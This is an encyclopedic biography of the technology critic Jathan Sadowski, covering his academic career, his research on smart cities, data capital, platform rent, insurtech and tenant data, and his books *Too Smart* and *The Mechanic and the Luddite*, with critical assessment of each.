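# Jathan Sadowski: career, books and criticism of technology

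## How did Sadowski get from Arizona State to Monash?

Jathan Sadowski is a social scientist at Monash University in Melbourne who studies digital technology and, increasingly, the insurance industry. He is a senior lecturer in the Faculty of Information Technology and belongs to the Emerging Technologies Research Lab. Since January 2026 he has held a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the national agency that funds university research outside medicine. He has written two books, *Too Smart* (2020) and *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025), and co-hosts the weekly podcast *This Machine Kills*.

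On his Monash University profile, Sadowski describes his subject as the political economy of information technology, the study of who owns technical systems, who pays for them, who profits from them and whom they govern. A researcher in this field who studied smart electricity meters would ask which company receives the readings and what it can do to the household with them, whereas an engineer would check whether the meters measure correctly. *Jathan Sadowski* (2020), a biographical note for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), summarises his approach as analysing the "interests, imperatives, and ideologies" behind the design and use of technical systems, a phrase that recurs in several of his later biographies.

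His doctoral training was in a neighbouring field, science and technology studies, which examines how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. The two fields overlap a good deal, but many researchers in science and technology studies observe scientists in laboratories or trace how a technical standard came about, and write little about money. Sadowski put ownership and profit at the centre of his work.

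### Rochester and Arizona State

*Jathan Sadowski on the Future of Cities*, an autumn 2014 interview with Joey Eschrich of Project Hieroglyph, is the fullest account of Sadowski's early path. Project Hieroglyph was an Arizona State University venture that brought science-fiction writers together with researchers. Sadowski told Eschrich that he entered the Rochester Institute of Technology, in New York State, as a polymer chemistry major and moved after a couple of years to political philosophy, ethics, sustainability and the philosophy of technology. He then took a master's degree in applied ethics at Arizona State and stayed for a doctorate, which the university awarded on 9 August 2016.

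The doctorate was in Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology, which is essentially science and technology studies. The programme trains people to research how societies choose, govern and live with new technologies, and lets them use methods from several disciplines. Sadowski's plan for his dissertation on "smart cities" shows this range. According to his student biography at platform.coop, a site about cooperatively owned online platforms, one part would analyse the language of corporate, government and media documents, another would take up social justice and political economy, and the last would develop a theory of how bodies, technologies and cities interact.

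The programme belonged to Arizona State's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes, and much of his work there was outside the dissertation. He worked with the Center for Nanotechnology in Society, which studied the social consequences of nanotechnology while the technology was still young and brought members of the public into the discussion. One of the center's projects, the Futurescape City Tours, took residents of a handful of US cities on walking tours of their own city. Participants looked at the technical systems a city depends on, especially the infrastructure that people stop noticing because it works, and deliberated about the role of those systems in urban life and what the city might become. The tours were done on foot so that people who might have little to say about "urban technology" in a meeting room could see it in front of them.

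Sadowski told Eschrich that his interest in cities grew out of this project. He had come to Arizona State from ethics and the philosophy of technology, and the tours introduced him to cities as a place to study both.

He was also the graduate research assistant for the Frankenstein Bicentennial Project, according to CSPO's page *Jathan Sadowski*. The project marked two hundred years since Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. He also drew on Frankenstein in the 2014 interview, where he used the name "Frankenstein's Metropolis" for a city whose technical systems come to control the people who built them.

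Sadowski also worked on technology assessment, which examines a technology's likely effects early enough for governments and the public to act on them. The United States had a dedicated body for this, the Office of Technology Assessment, until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. In 2015 Sadowski and David Guston, the political scientist who directed the Center for Nanotechnology in Society, published an article on recent American developments in the practice in *Technikfolgenabschätzung – Theorie und Praxis*, a German journal devoted to the subject. Sadowski learned technology assessment from Guston, one of its leading American academics. Readers of his later books may not expect this work, because technology assessment is a reformist practice that aims to give existing institutions better advice.

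Throughout this time, he also worked as a freelance journalist. His earliest essay for the magazine *The New Inquiry*, about smartphone apps that offer to make moral decisions for their users, is dated 5 October 2012 on his author page there, *Jathan Sadowski*. He followed it with pieces on Google Glass, Google's computerised spectacles, in March 2013 and on resistance to algorithmic systems in April 2015. He also wrote for *Slate*, *Wired*, *Al Jazeera America* and *The Baffler*.

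The subjects of these pieces shifted over the years. The 2012 essay is about an ethical question, whether people should hand their judgment to a machine. In July 2014 he wrote in *Al Jazeera America* about the trade in biometric data, the measurements of faces, irises and fingerprints that firms and governments use to identify people. The same month, in *The Baffler*, he criticised the idea of the "digital native", the child who supposedly learns best when online, and argued that its main promoters were education-technology consultants with something to sell. Both 2014 pieces are about who makes money from an idea. In 2015 he wrote about Uber's designs on city government and, with the writer Astra Taylor, about "digital redlining", a term that refers to American lenders' past practice of refusing mortgages to whole neighbourhoods. He noticed the change himself, telling Eschrich that he had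 come to think of himself as less a technology writer than "a political writer who cares about technology".

### Delft and Sydney

After his doctorate, Sadowski went to Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. This is the worst documented step of his career, and the best evidence for it is his chapter in *Our Digital Rights to the City*, a 35-page pamphlet about technology and urban injustice, edited by Shaw and Graham (2016) and published by Meatspace Press, a small publisher. He signed the chapter from Delft and gave a Delft email address. The pamphlet's trade listing (Meatspace Press, 2017) gives the paperback's publication date as 6 February 2017, so he was at Delft, or had at least taken up an affiliation there, within about six months of receiving his doctorate.

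Sadowski's byline is first-hand evidence that he worked at Delft, but it gives no job title or dates. A postdoctoral position in the ethics of technology is a reasonable guess, since Delft has a large group in that field and he has a master's in applied ethics, but his duties there are undocumented. His collaboration with the Delft researcher Roy Bendor continued after he left the job.

By the time that collaboration was published, Sadowski had moved to Australia. *Selling Smartness* (Sadowski and Bendor, 2019), an article on how technology companies describe the smart city, lists Sadowski at the University of Sydney and Bendor at Delft. The Canadian books site 49th Shelf, on its page *Jathan Sadowski*, gives his Sydney job title as Postdoctoral Research Fellow in Smart Cities in the School of Architecture, Design and Planning. His current Monash biography omits both Delft and Sydney, which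 can make it look as though he went straight from Arizona to Melbourne.

An Australian Research Council (ARC) grant for research on smart cities probably funded the Sydney fellowship. The property and sustainability news site The Fifth Estate reported that the school had new ARC money and was hiring a postdoctoral research fellow in smart cities. Robyn Dowling, a professor there, said she and a colleague at the University of Wollongong wanted to find out how local governments were using smart technology, or trying to. The University of Sydney's *Research to understand the impact of ‘smart city’ strategies* described the joint project as a study of how such technology helps to run cities and what its social, political and economic implications might be. Neither announcement names Sadowski, but the school, job title and topic all match, and a school of architecture is unlikely to have had many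 such posts.

If that is right, the job changed the kind of evidence he worked with. His dissertation plan had relied on documents and theory. A project on councils that were buying and installing these systems, or failing to, brought him closer to the officials who had to make them work.

### Research fellow to senior lecturer

He was a research fellow at Monash by April 2020, according to an ACOLA biography from that month. The lab had announced his arrival in Monash University's *Dr Jathan Sadowski joins lab as a research fellow*, saying he would work on several of its projects and had expertise in "the political economy of smart technologies".

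As a research fellow, Sadowski worked on other people's projects as well as his own. His author page on Monash Lens, the university's news site, mentions studies of how people live in smart homes and how energy companies forecast household demand. His Monash profile also lists a commission he led for the City of Melbourne from June to September 2020, on a "visual sensing language" for the city. His co-investigators included the anthropologist Sarah Pink, the lab's director. He also joined the editorial boards of two book series, one on ethics, law and technology and the other on technoscience and society.

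For part of this period he held a research fellowship in both the lab and the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), according to his biography at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The centre spans several universities and studies systems that make decisions about people, or steer them, with little human involvement. He is now an associate investigator at its Monash node alongside his university post, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Jathan Sadowski*.

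He was still a research fellow on 17 August 2021, when the centre announced that he had won a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award, or DECRA. Dela Cruz (2021) explained in *ADM+S Researchers Receive Discovery Early Career Research Award 2022* that these ARC awards give early-career researchers the time and money to run their own project. The award shifted Sadowski's research from smart homes and smart cities to insurtech, the digital technology that companies use to price, sell and manage insurance.

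The Australian Research Council's grant record, *Everyday Insurtech* (2021), lists an award of A$421,200 running from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2024. A Monash University page for prospective research students gives the dates as 2022–2025, but it also describes the project as three years long, which matches the grant record, so the grant record is more reliable here.

Sadowski proposed the first major empirical study of insurtech in Australia, with a focus on car, health and property cover. According to the grant summary, the study would help avoid harms such as unfair discrimination and targeted surveillance, and would also help provide "more effective and efficient insurance services for Australians". The lab's own page, Monash University's *Everyday Insurtech*, is more critical. It describes insurance as a powerful regime of "anticipatory control and actuarial governance", meaning that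 it steers what people do by calculating and pricing their risks. Some of the difference is due to audience, since applicants for public money have to state a national benefit. The lab's wording is closer to Sadowski's own, since he says on the same page that insurance "is a major form of governance in our lives". He worked with two fellow investigators, Kelly Lewis and Paria Eskandarpour, and combined market research with ethnography, or close observation of the people who work in the industry.

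His next title was senior research fellow, according to biographies on the Monash page for research students and from the Brisbane Writers Festival. Neither biography is dated, but the Monash one mentions the DECRA, so he became a senior research fellow after August 2021 and before the middle of 2025, by which time he was a senior lecturer. The two titles are equally senior in Australian universities, but a lecturer's post normally includes teaching, while a research fellow's often depends on the next grant.

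That next grant, an ARC Future Fellowship, came in July 2025. The ARC awarded 100 of these fellowships to mid-career researchers that year, at a total of A$114.6 million, according to ADM+S Centre's *ARC Future Fellowships awarded to ADM+S researchers* (2025). Thirteen went to Monash, more than to any other university. Sadowski's was worth A$1,131,800 at the announcement, and the ARC has since raised it to A$1,156,271. The official entry, Australian Research Council's *Crisis, Insurance, and the Techno-Politics of Climate Risk Governance*, lists the dates as 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2029. The lab's page for the project lists 2025–2028, probably because the ARC counts 2025 as the first year of funding.

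The fellowship continues his work on insurance but shifts the focus from new technology to climate change. After repeated floods, fires and storms, a growing number of Australians cannot get or afford insurance for their homes. Sadowski plans fieldwork with the specialists who build computer models of climate risk, the reinsurance companies that insure the insurers, and the communities most exposed to disasters. "We need to understand who is making decisions about risk," he said in Monash University's announcement, *Monash researcher awarded $1.1M ARC Future Fellowship to tackle climate insurance crisis*. He had asked much the same question about smart cities ten years earlier, when he wanted to know who had authority over the sensors.

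The ARC classifies the project as sociology, with urban geography and the social study of science as secondary fields, although Sadowski, who runs it, works in a faculty of information technology. He has also committed to developing policy proposals with a think tank and testing them on partners in industry and government. That brings him closer again to the advisory work he did with Guston. In March 2026, two months into the fellowship, Monash still listed him as a senior lecturer and Future Fellow.

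## What has his research found, and with whom?

Sadowski began with smart cities, then studied how companies make money from data, and now works mainly on insurance and housing. His early papers, written alone or with one co-author, are theory and close readings of documents. His later work involves interviews, fieldwork and bigger teams. Monash University credits him with three prizes for most-cited article in 2022, from the journals that published his main papers on smart cities, data and rent.

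### Smart cities

"Smart city" is a contested label for cities that build sensors, networks and data analysis into their services and infrastructure. Sadowski's dissertation plan covered the official language and political economy of smart cities, as well as "cyborg urbanization", the way people, devices and cities have become intertwined, as when a resident needs a phone to park and a card to enter the office. According to his CSPO page, he also wanted to know how people put smart cities into practice, who makes the decisions and whom they affect.

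Sadowski was still a student when he published his first theory of the smart city, *The spectrum of control* (2015), with Frank Pasquale, an American law professor who studies secretive algorithms in finance. They used the work of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze to explain what health wristbands, facial-recognition cameras and police control rooms have in common. Deleuze thought that modern power works by continuously granting and refusing access. He wrote of "dividuals", people whom systems break up into separate pieces of data. A biometric lock, for example, reads only a fingerprint, and a scanner reads only the chip in a wallet. He called a spreading network of this kind a "rhizome", after plants that send up shoots all over a garden. A "password" is whatever gets a person through the network, such as a PIN or a bank card, and it may stop working at any time.

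The spectrum in the title runs from quiet monitoring, such as biometric scanning, to automated policing. Sadowski and Pasquale put these on one scale because equipment that a city installs for one purpose can later serve another. A biometric lock that secures a building can also log the people it turns away, and the authorities may want that list. They also doubt that consent protects anyone. People could easily do without a mobile phone when few others had one, but so much now depends on having one that agreeing to the terms is hardly a choice.

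Their examples are not equally strong evidence. Lenders had begun to disable borrowers' cars remotely as soon as a payment was late, but the traffic system whose cranes lift offenders off the road is a thought experiment by the legal theorist Lawrence Solum. The case for a single spectrum depends on how often data move from harmless uses to punitive ones, which a few striking examples cannot show.

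Sadowski also studied how companies talked about cities. In an early abstract of *Selling Smartness*, from his Arizona State years, he singled out an article in which two Cisco executives called for "rethinking the contract with citizens". He argued that a corporate contract was replacing the social one. He wrote the full paper with Bendor.

Sadowski and Bendor studied the story that IBM and Cisco, then the two leading sellers of smart-city systems, told about cities. They gathered more than 75 documents from about a decade, including speeches, white papers, financial reports and advertisements, and used the Internet Archive to recover pages that the companies had changed or deleted. They read each document closely and coded it for recurring themes, first for each company separately and then for both together. They treated the smart city as a "sociotechnical imaginary", Sheila Jasanoff and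 Sang-Hyun Kim's term for a shared picture of a desirable future that guides which technologies people build and fund. Most researchers had used the idea to study governments.

Both companies told much the same story. They began with three crises: fast-growing cities overload their infrastructure, austerity leaves councils short of money, and climate change threatens disaster. They then offered a theory of the city that made these problems fixable. IBM called the city a "system of systems" and proposed sensors to collect data, networks to pool it and software to analyse it. Cisco called it a "network of networks" and promoted an "Internet of Everything". The companies then presented their products, above all the control room, where staff watch a wall of screens. IBM helped Rio de Janeiro set one up in 2010 that drew on data from 30 agencies. The story ended with installation, the stage at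 which Cisco told city leaders that the debate about why to become smart was over.

According to Sadowski and Bendor, this story helped the companies fit a jumble of products, from parking to policing, into one coherent vision, sell that vision to city leaders, and crowd out other ideas of what a smart city might be. They call the vision both "reactionary" and "visionary" because it promises a new kind of city while leaving the political and economic order much as it was.

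Company documents are good evidence that IBM and Cisco told a coherent story, and fair evidence of their motives, since marketing is meant to sell. Showing whether the story crowded out alternatives would take evidence about mayors and planners. IBM's chief executive claimed more than 2,000 smart-city "engagements" by 2013, and Cisco claimed some 120 deployments, but these figures don't show whether alternatives were crowded out or what the systems did in use.

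Some cities clearly had plans of their own. Barcelona was a testing ground for Cisco until a left-wing mayor took office in 2015 and started a "city data commons". The geographer Alan Wiig, whom Sadowski and Bendor cite, found that a city can use an IBM project to attract investors whether or not the project solves its intended problem. Sadowski and Bendor themselves warn against overestimating the companies' power and call for research on how particular cities follow the corporate plan or depart from it.

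Sadowski was less cautious in an essay for *Real Life* magazine that November. He called "smart city" a "misleading euphemism" and proposed "captured city" instead. He saw Ring, Amazon's networked doorbell camera, as a sign that companies had overtaken government departments as the main source of new urban surveillance. Fink (2019) summarised the essay for planners in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Smart City*.

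### Data and rent

IBM and Cisco urged cities to collect far more data than anyone had an immediate use for. Sadowski tried to explain why in a second 2019 article, *When data is capital*. He argued that companies accumulate data for much the same reason that they accumulate money. Other writers had treated data as a commodity, either a raw material ("the new oil") or a product that people make by using Facebook and that companies then sell. Sadowski thought both views missed why firms keep data they may never use or sell.

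The argument starts from Karl Marx's distinction between two kinds of exchange. A worker sells labour for money and spends the money on coffee. Marx wrote this as C–M–C, commodity to money to commodity, and it ends when the worker drinks the coffee. Money becomes capital when an investor uses it to buy goods in order to sell them for more, which Marx wrote as M–C–M′, where M′ is larger than M. This cycle has no natural end, because the investor reinvests M′.

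Sadowski takes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu the idea that capital need not be money. A university degree or well-placed friends also count, since people can convert them into money under the right conditions. Sadowski argues that data fit both Bourdieu's account of capital and Marx's. Companies can sometimes turn data into money, as Bourdieu's theory requires, and they keep collecting more without end, as Marx's theory requires. He quotes Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who has held senior posts at Google and Baidu, as saying that "sometimes we launch products not for the revenue, but for the data".

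His everyday example is the refrigerator. An ordinary one earns its maker money only when it is sold. A smart one records which brands the household likes, when people eat and what is about to run out. The maker can use these records to show advertisements, recommend sponsored recipes or order groceries, and can keep them in case it finds another use. Because the fridge produces data for as long as the household uses it, the maker may profit from selling it cheaply.

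Sadowski sees the pursuit of data in a 2017 dispute, when Whirlpool asked the US government for tariffs on appliances from LG and Samsung, whose cheap smart models were taking its customers. The Korean firms may have wanted data, but companies also cut prices just to win market share, so the case is weak evidence for his view.

He then lists six ways that data create value, though he introduces them as five: profiling people, optimising systems, controlling things, modelling probabilities, building products and maintaining the value of assets.

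He also prefers the word "extraction" to "collection", because he thinks companies take data without meaningful consent or fair payment. On consent, he cites an estimate that a person would need 76 eight-hour days to read the privacy policies they encounter in a year. Fair payment is harder to judge, because one person's data become valuable mainly when combined with data from millions of others. To show the harm that can follow, he cites "Digital Redlining", his 2015 essay with Astra Taylor on the predatory practices that finance and data firms share.

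The comparison with Marx is incomplete because data have no common unit like money's, which lets an investor check that M′ is larger than M. Sadowski also concedes that the conditions for turning data into money may never arrive. A firm that doubles its records may be no richer. His evidence that companies regard data as capital relies on statements from Oracle, IBM and Siemens, which all sell data systems. He had treated similar statements as a sales pitch in *Selling Smartness*.

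*Making data colonialism liveable*, an article in the *Internet Policy Review*, raises a broader objection, though not in reply to him. It presents turning social life into data as the start of a new colonialism, larger than capitalism, because companies appropriate human life itself. Sadowski also uses the phrase "data colonialism", for Facebook's and Google's expansion in India and Africa, but he regards it as a familiar way for capitalism to find new profits. If data is capital, governments can restrict it as they restrict capital, and he suggests limits on what firms may collect, where they may send it and how much they may hold. Such limits would probably look too modest to someone who sees a new colonialism.

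In *The Internet of Landlords*, Sadowski (2020) argues that Uber, Amazon and other companies that own digital platforms act like landlords. In the classical theory he builds on, rent is income from controlling access to something, usually land, and landlords create no new value but take a share of the wages and profits that others earn. Sadowski argues that platform companies do the same when they place themselves in the middle of other people's transactions, and that calling the result a "service" disguises the rent.

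Sadowski compares a platform to a shopping mall, whose owner builds and maintains the place and takes a cut of the trade there. Rent theorists call this a form of "differential rent", because it comes from investment in the property. Owners can earn more from "absolute rent", which they can charge once they have created a monopoly. He thinks Amazon can now do this with its cloud-computing business, on which much of the internet runs.

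Platforms collect this rent in data as well as money. They can also collect it on things other people have bought, which Sadowski calls "digital enclosure". A farmer who pays $100,000 for a tractor owns the hardware, but John Deere only licenses the software that makes it run. The company can therefore shut out independent mechanics, charge heavily for authorised repairs and gather data on when, where and how the farmer works. Sadowski likens this to buying a house and finding that the previous owner has kept the kitchen. He also describes a growing alliance between technology investors and property investors, who back software that collects rent and handles evictions for landlords with thousands of homes.

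In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, a *New Left Review* essay on the wider debate, Morozov asks whether companies such as Google and Amazon are rentiers or capitalists. Amazon's warehouses and data centres cost a great deal to build and run, so some of its income looks like ordinary profit. Sadowski says that rent is only part of what platforms earn, which partly answers the objection, but he does not say how large that part is. He cites UN figures on the world's 20 most valuable companies, in which the share of technology and consumer services rose from 16% of market value in 2009 to 56% in 2018, but the companies could have grown that much without living off rent.

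Others think he does not go far enough. *Rentier capitalism, technofascism and the destruction of the commons* sets out the view, associated with the economist Yanis Varoufakis, that digital rent has ended capitalism and replaced it with "technofeudalism", in which users are "cloud serfs". Sadowski had already rejected the feudal comparison in 2020. He regards platforms as a product of capitalism and rent as one of its normal sources of income.

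His remedy is public ownership or control. *The Internet of Landlords Makes Renters of Us All*, a popular version of the argument in the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library, calls for redistributing power over data and infrastructure to the public. In 2021 he argued for collective control of data in a *Nature* comment written with the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. This follows from his view that clicking "agree" gives a person no real say, so adding more consent boxes would not help.

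### Insurance and housing

Sadowski has studied insurance, an industry that relied on data long before the internet. A traditional car insurer sorts drivers by a few facts, such as age, address and past claims, and sets a price for the year. With insurtech, it can also use a device in the car to track each customer's speed and hard braking, and respond with a discount, a warning or a higher price. This is called "behavioural insurance". Supporters say that careful drivers should pay less and that warnings prevent accidents. Critics object to the surveillance and worry about people whose job or neighbourhood makes them look risky.

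Monash University lists an April 2025 article in *Computer Law & Security Review* that Sadowski wrote with the legal scholar Zofia Bednarz and with Kelly Lewis, who worked with him on his insurtech project. The article is about behavioural insurance and the effects of non-personal data on individuals, groups and societies. Non-personal data do not identify anyone, and privacy law mostly does not regulate them.

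Anonymous data can still affect what people pay. If an insurer learns from anonymous trip records that night-shift workers in one suburb crash more often, it can charge more to every nurse who lives there, including those who never shared any driving data. Asking each nurse for consent would not help, because the insurer learned the pattern from other people. Insurers have always priced by group, but insurtech lets them define many more groups, including ones that customers would not recognise.

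Sadowski's work on housing goes back at least to 2019, when he and Sophia Maalsen, of the University of Sydney, published *The smart home on FIRE* (FIRE stands for finance, insurance and real estate). Researchers have since applied ideas about platforms and rent to landlords. Nethercote (2023), in *Platform landlords*, argued that corporate landlords are adopting the logic of rentier platforms and using renters' personal data to get more value from their buildings. But most Australian landlords are individuals who hire an estate agent, so it was unclear how far such arguments applied to them.

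Sadowski was one of eleven researchers from four universities who studied the Australian case, in a team led by Maalsen. The Australian Housing and Urban Research Institute (AHURI) published their study, *Implications of tenant data collection in housing* (Maalsen, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. The team mapped the property software on the market, made trial rental applications in New South Wales and Victoria, and interviewed property managers, social-housing managers and policymakers. They also compared Australian law with rules in Europe, the United States and Singapore.

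Private renters typically hand over identity documents, payslips, bank statements and references, and agents may also check databases of past tenants. Software, sometimes with AI, then scores the applications or checks that they are complete, but a property manager still decides whom to recommend. Social-housing tenants give up more information, since their applications may include medical assessments and police reports about domestic violence, and housing providers record arrears, incidents and wellbeing throughout the tenancy.

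Renters may not know that software is used to assess them, or how. In the University of Sydney's *Algorithms now assess rental applications* (2026), Maalsen said this leaves them unable to challenge decisions or correct errors. The researchers also had little way of telling whether a tenant's score came from a simple set of rules or a complex neural network, which limits what the study can establish about bias.

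Some property managers kept tenants' data in case they had to make an insurance claim on the property. Maalsen and colleagues want insurers to explain what they need so that agents do not collect too much. This complicates Sadowski's theory of data as capital, because these managers kept data as a precaution rather than to accumulate it, and many were trying to keep less. The software companies fit the theory better, since they gain both money and data at each step of the rental process.

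No Australian statute deals specifically with digital companies that handle tenants' data, and the Privacy Act exempts small businesses, which include most estate agencies. The team's options for reform include extending the Act to small businesses, standardising application forms, guaranteeing a way to apply offline, and possibly banning automated assessment of tenants until general rules are in place. AHURI's *Adapting to data hungry PropTech* (2026), a summary for policymakers, also suggests letting tenants move their application data between platforms, so that no dominant company controls access to the market.

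The study is milder than the papers Sadowski wrote alone. Maalsen and colleagues say that rental discrimination predates the software, which may amplify it but could also help reduce it. Property managers told them that platforms made it easier to obey the law, for example by deleting tenants' data automatically after 30 days. Social-housing providers can use similar tools to find the people in greatest need. The team also warns against collecting too little data, because a short standard form may leave applicants no room to explain unusual circumstances.

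Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, soon reached a similar view on the central complaint of over-collection. In April 2026 she found that the rental platform 2Apply had collected excessive personal information by unfair means. 2Apply had processed more than 8.5 million applications by March 2025.

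## What do his two books argue, and how were they received?

Sadowski wrote both books for general readers, and both build a larger case from arguments he first made in journals. *Too Smart* (MIT Press, 2020) is about why so many everyday objects now collect data and who gains from it. *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (University of California Press, 2025) is about technology and capitalism in general, and what people should do about machines that work against them.

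### *Too Smart*

In *Too Smart*, Sadowski starts with toothbrushes that grade their owners' brushing and umbrellas that warn of rain. He calls an object "smart" if it has built-in digital technology that collects data, connects to a network and gives enhanced control, according to cristobalrn (2020), who summarised the book in Spanish for a research site at Mexico's national university. Sadowski thinks companies and governments have much more say in the spread of such products than customers do, although customer demand is the usual explanation. He also thinks people who never look for smart products get them anyway with the next upgrade.

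He traces the design of these products to two "imperatives", collection and control, which drive digital capitalism as the pursuit of profit drives capitalism in general. Battista (2021) quotes his definitions in *When Big Brother gets smart*, a review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Collection means extracting "all data, from all sources, by any means possible", and control means using what companies learn to "monitor, manage, and manipulate the world and its people".

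The remote shut-off for borrowers' cars, which he had already discussed with Pasquale, does both. Sadowski explains in *Too Smart* that the device also shows the lender where the car is at all times. The lender can disable the car if the borrower drives outside an approved area, a limit it could not enforce without the location data.

The middle of the book has a chapter each on the self, the home and the city. One example in the chapter on the self is the fitness tracker. It shows wearers their steps and progress towards a goal, but the same records may also affect what their health insurance costs and covers. Wearers can take the tracker off, whereas warehouse workers cannot put down the handheld scanners that time how fast they pick items from the shelves, and the results affect their pay.

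A smart thermostat keeps the living room at the temperature a family likes. It also reports their electricity use, which the utility can consult when deciding which hours to charge more for. This is a weaker example than the car lender's because power costs more to supply when demand is high. A higher evening price may only reflect that cost, and a family that can run its washing machine at midday may save money.

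His city example is New Orleans, which quietly adopted a policing system from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The system tracked people's movements, payments, contacts and social media and looked for connections among them, so the police could learn about the daily lives of residents who had broken no law. These residents had even less choice than the warehouse workers, since most did not know the system existed.

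Sadowski calls the politics of smart technology authoritarian because a small group of very rich people, almost all white men, make decisions that shape everyone's life without involving anyone else. He adds that this requires no conspiracy. By that definition, most of the economy is authoritarian, since the public has never voted on what carmakers and supermarkets sell. Sadowski might well agree, since the first of the book's ten central theses is that digital capitalism keeps "the same essential features of exclusion, extraction, and exploitation" as the older kind. According to cristobalrn, this sense of history is the book's advantage over Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the best-known book on the subject, which emphasises what is new.

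Sadowski also makes more provocative claims. He says that people should see common data collection practices as theft or exploitation, and that turning a person into data is a form of violence, though not always a severe one. He has a point that a crude score can lead to someone losing a home or a job. But if "violence" also covers the records behind a shoe advertisement, the word no longer distinguishes serious harm from trivial harm.

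He proposes three remedies, which he calls "deconstructing capital, democratizing innovation, and demanding data". The first involves "unmaking" technologies that do not improve life or benefit society. He thinks this would rule out nearly all smart technology designed for data extraction and social control. The second would give workers and users a say in which technologies companies develop and how. He points out that governments already pay for much of the early research and carry the risk, while companies keep the rewards. The third is public ownership of data. Uber records how people move around a city and charges local governments for what it learns. A public repository could hold these records instead, and planners could use them to improve public transport.

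Battista understood the third remedy as making personal information each person's private property. This is a misreading, since Sadowski's words are "collectivize data" and "public ownership", but he invites it by calling data collection theft, which implies that somebody already owned the data. Private ownership would also work very differently from public ownership, because individuals could sell their data, and a company that now demands agreement to its terms could just as easily demand a sale.

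*Too Smart* was well received. *Nature* named it one of its top five science reads and called it a "hype- and jargon-free warning", according to Monash University's *Book release*. Battista also recommended it, but with reservations. She wrote that Sadowski's descriptions "dance between reality and potentiality". She was not convinced that his remedies would be enough, and finished the book thinking that her own situation, with a phone, car, alarm and city all collecting her data, was "far too complex to solve or escape".

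### *The Mechanic and the Luddite*

The title of his second book, *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, published on 7 January 2025, refers to two kinds of knowledge. The mechanic knows how a machine is put together and how its parts work, while the Luddite knows whom it serves and when people should take it apart, "to be rebuilt for new purposes or destroyed for good", according to the publisher's description. With the rental software that Sadowski later helped to study, for example, a mechanic could trace how an applicant's payslips turn into a score, and a Luddite would ask whether the score helps the tenant or only the landlord, and whether agents should use it at all.

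*The Mechanic and the Luddite* has eight chapters: "Two Systems", "Two Models", "Innovation", "Data", "Labor", "Landlords", "Risk" and "Futures". The two systems are technology and capitalism, which Sadowski believes have fused into one, "technological capitalism". The chapters on data and landlords rework his journal articles on those subjects. Zorman (2025), in a review for the Slovenian journal *Teorija in praksa*, describes the whole book as a collection of earlier work in which each chapter can stand alone.

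In "Innovation", Sadowski argues that the word has no fixed meaning, so whoever defines it also shapes which technologies exist. In Silicon Valley that power belongs to venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies. Most of these companies fail, so the investors look for the few that could grow enormously and cover the losses on the rest. They are unlikely to fund a useful product that would support only a modest business. Sadowski coins the term "innovation realism" for the resulting inability of people in the industry to imagine technology developing any other way. He adapted it from "capitalist realism", the British critic Mark Fisher's name for the feeling that capitalism has no alternative.

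According to Forelle's (2026) review of *The Mechanic and the Luddite* in the *International Journal of Communication*, Sadowski also makes a harsher charge in the chapter, that venture capital is a way for the wealthy to avoid tax and almost totally fails to deliver the progress it promises. This goes too far, because venture capitalists backed Google and Amazon early on, and people use what those companies built, however much power they now have. His point about imagination is stronger, although Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, initially developed without venture capital.

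Sadowski relies most heavily on Karl Marx in "Labor". When a worker adds $300 of value to goods in a day and her employer pays her $200, the remaining $100 is what Marx called surplus value. He thought that all profit came from it. In his theory, a machine passes on the value that went into making it but creates no new value. Sadowski therefore rejects the idea of AI as a "perpetual value machine" that makes money without workers. He points to the people behind such systems, who label data and moderate posts, often in poorer countries. He calls services that hide these workers Potemkin AI.

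Sadowski's claim that machines cannot create value depends entirely on Marx's theory of value, which most economists reject. A reader can accept what he says about hidden workers without accepting that theory. Forelle recommends the chapter as a "handy crash course in Marxist thought", but is disappointed that Sadowski stays so close to Marxist theory without reflecting on its weaknesses.

"Risk" is about finance and insurance. Sadowski describes a shift over several decades from shared risk to risk that each person has to manage alone. If a hundred households pay the same premium and one floods, the other ninety-nine help pay for the damage. Once an insurer can estimate the danger to each house, it gives those on high ground a discount and may refuse to cover those by the river. Companies call this optimisation, but Sadowski argues that it traps people who are already disadvantaged, because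 they look risky and so pay more. Machine-learning models make this worse, since they reduce people's lives to probabilities that look neutral and that outsiders cannot inspect.

This is a good argument about fairness, but it leaves out that cheap insurance by the river encourages people to build there. Anyone who wants to share the risk again has to decide how much of the cost people on high ground should pay, and whether the houses by the river should stay.

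### Marx and the Luddites

Sadowski also takes his method from Marx. He begins with who owns and works the machines and only then considers what people say about them. The subtitle, *A Ruthless Criticism of Technology and Capitalism*, echoes the young Marx's call for a ruthless criticism of everything that exists. Sadowski uses Marx's concept of "subsumption" as well, the process by which capital reshapes work, and eventually the rest of life, to suit its needs.

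Sadowski set out his view of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, in *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too*, a 2021 essay on Monash Lens. Many of the machines they broke were not new, although people now use "Luddite" for anyone who fears new gadgets. The gig mill, which raised the nap on cloth, had been in use for more than a century. The Luddites chose machines whose owners paid badly, ignored safety or sped up the work. Within a single factory they might smash one owner's machines and leave another's alone. Parliament made frame-breaking a hanging offence, and the army hunted the Luddites down.

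Sadowski takes two lessons from this. One is to judge a technology by what it is doing to people now, which the historian David Noble called understanding "technology in the present tense". The other is that people who fully understand a machine can still reasonably refuse it. His example of a modern Luddite tool is antitrust law, which governments could use to break up the largest technology companies. He does not think modern Luddites need to smash devices such as smart fridges.

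Historians disagree about how far the Luddites fit this picture. According to an essay in American Scientist, some think the workers objected to the machines themselves. Others think their motives were economic, and that they broke machines because strikes and collective bargaining were illegal and the machines were the owners' most exposed property. The second view is closer to Sadowski's, but it also makes the Luddites less useful as a model for judging technology, because workers who broke machines in order to bargain may have had no particular theory of machinery.

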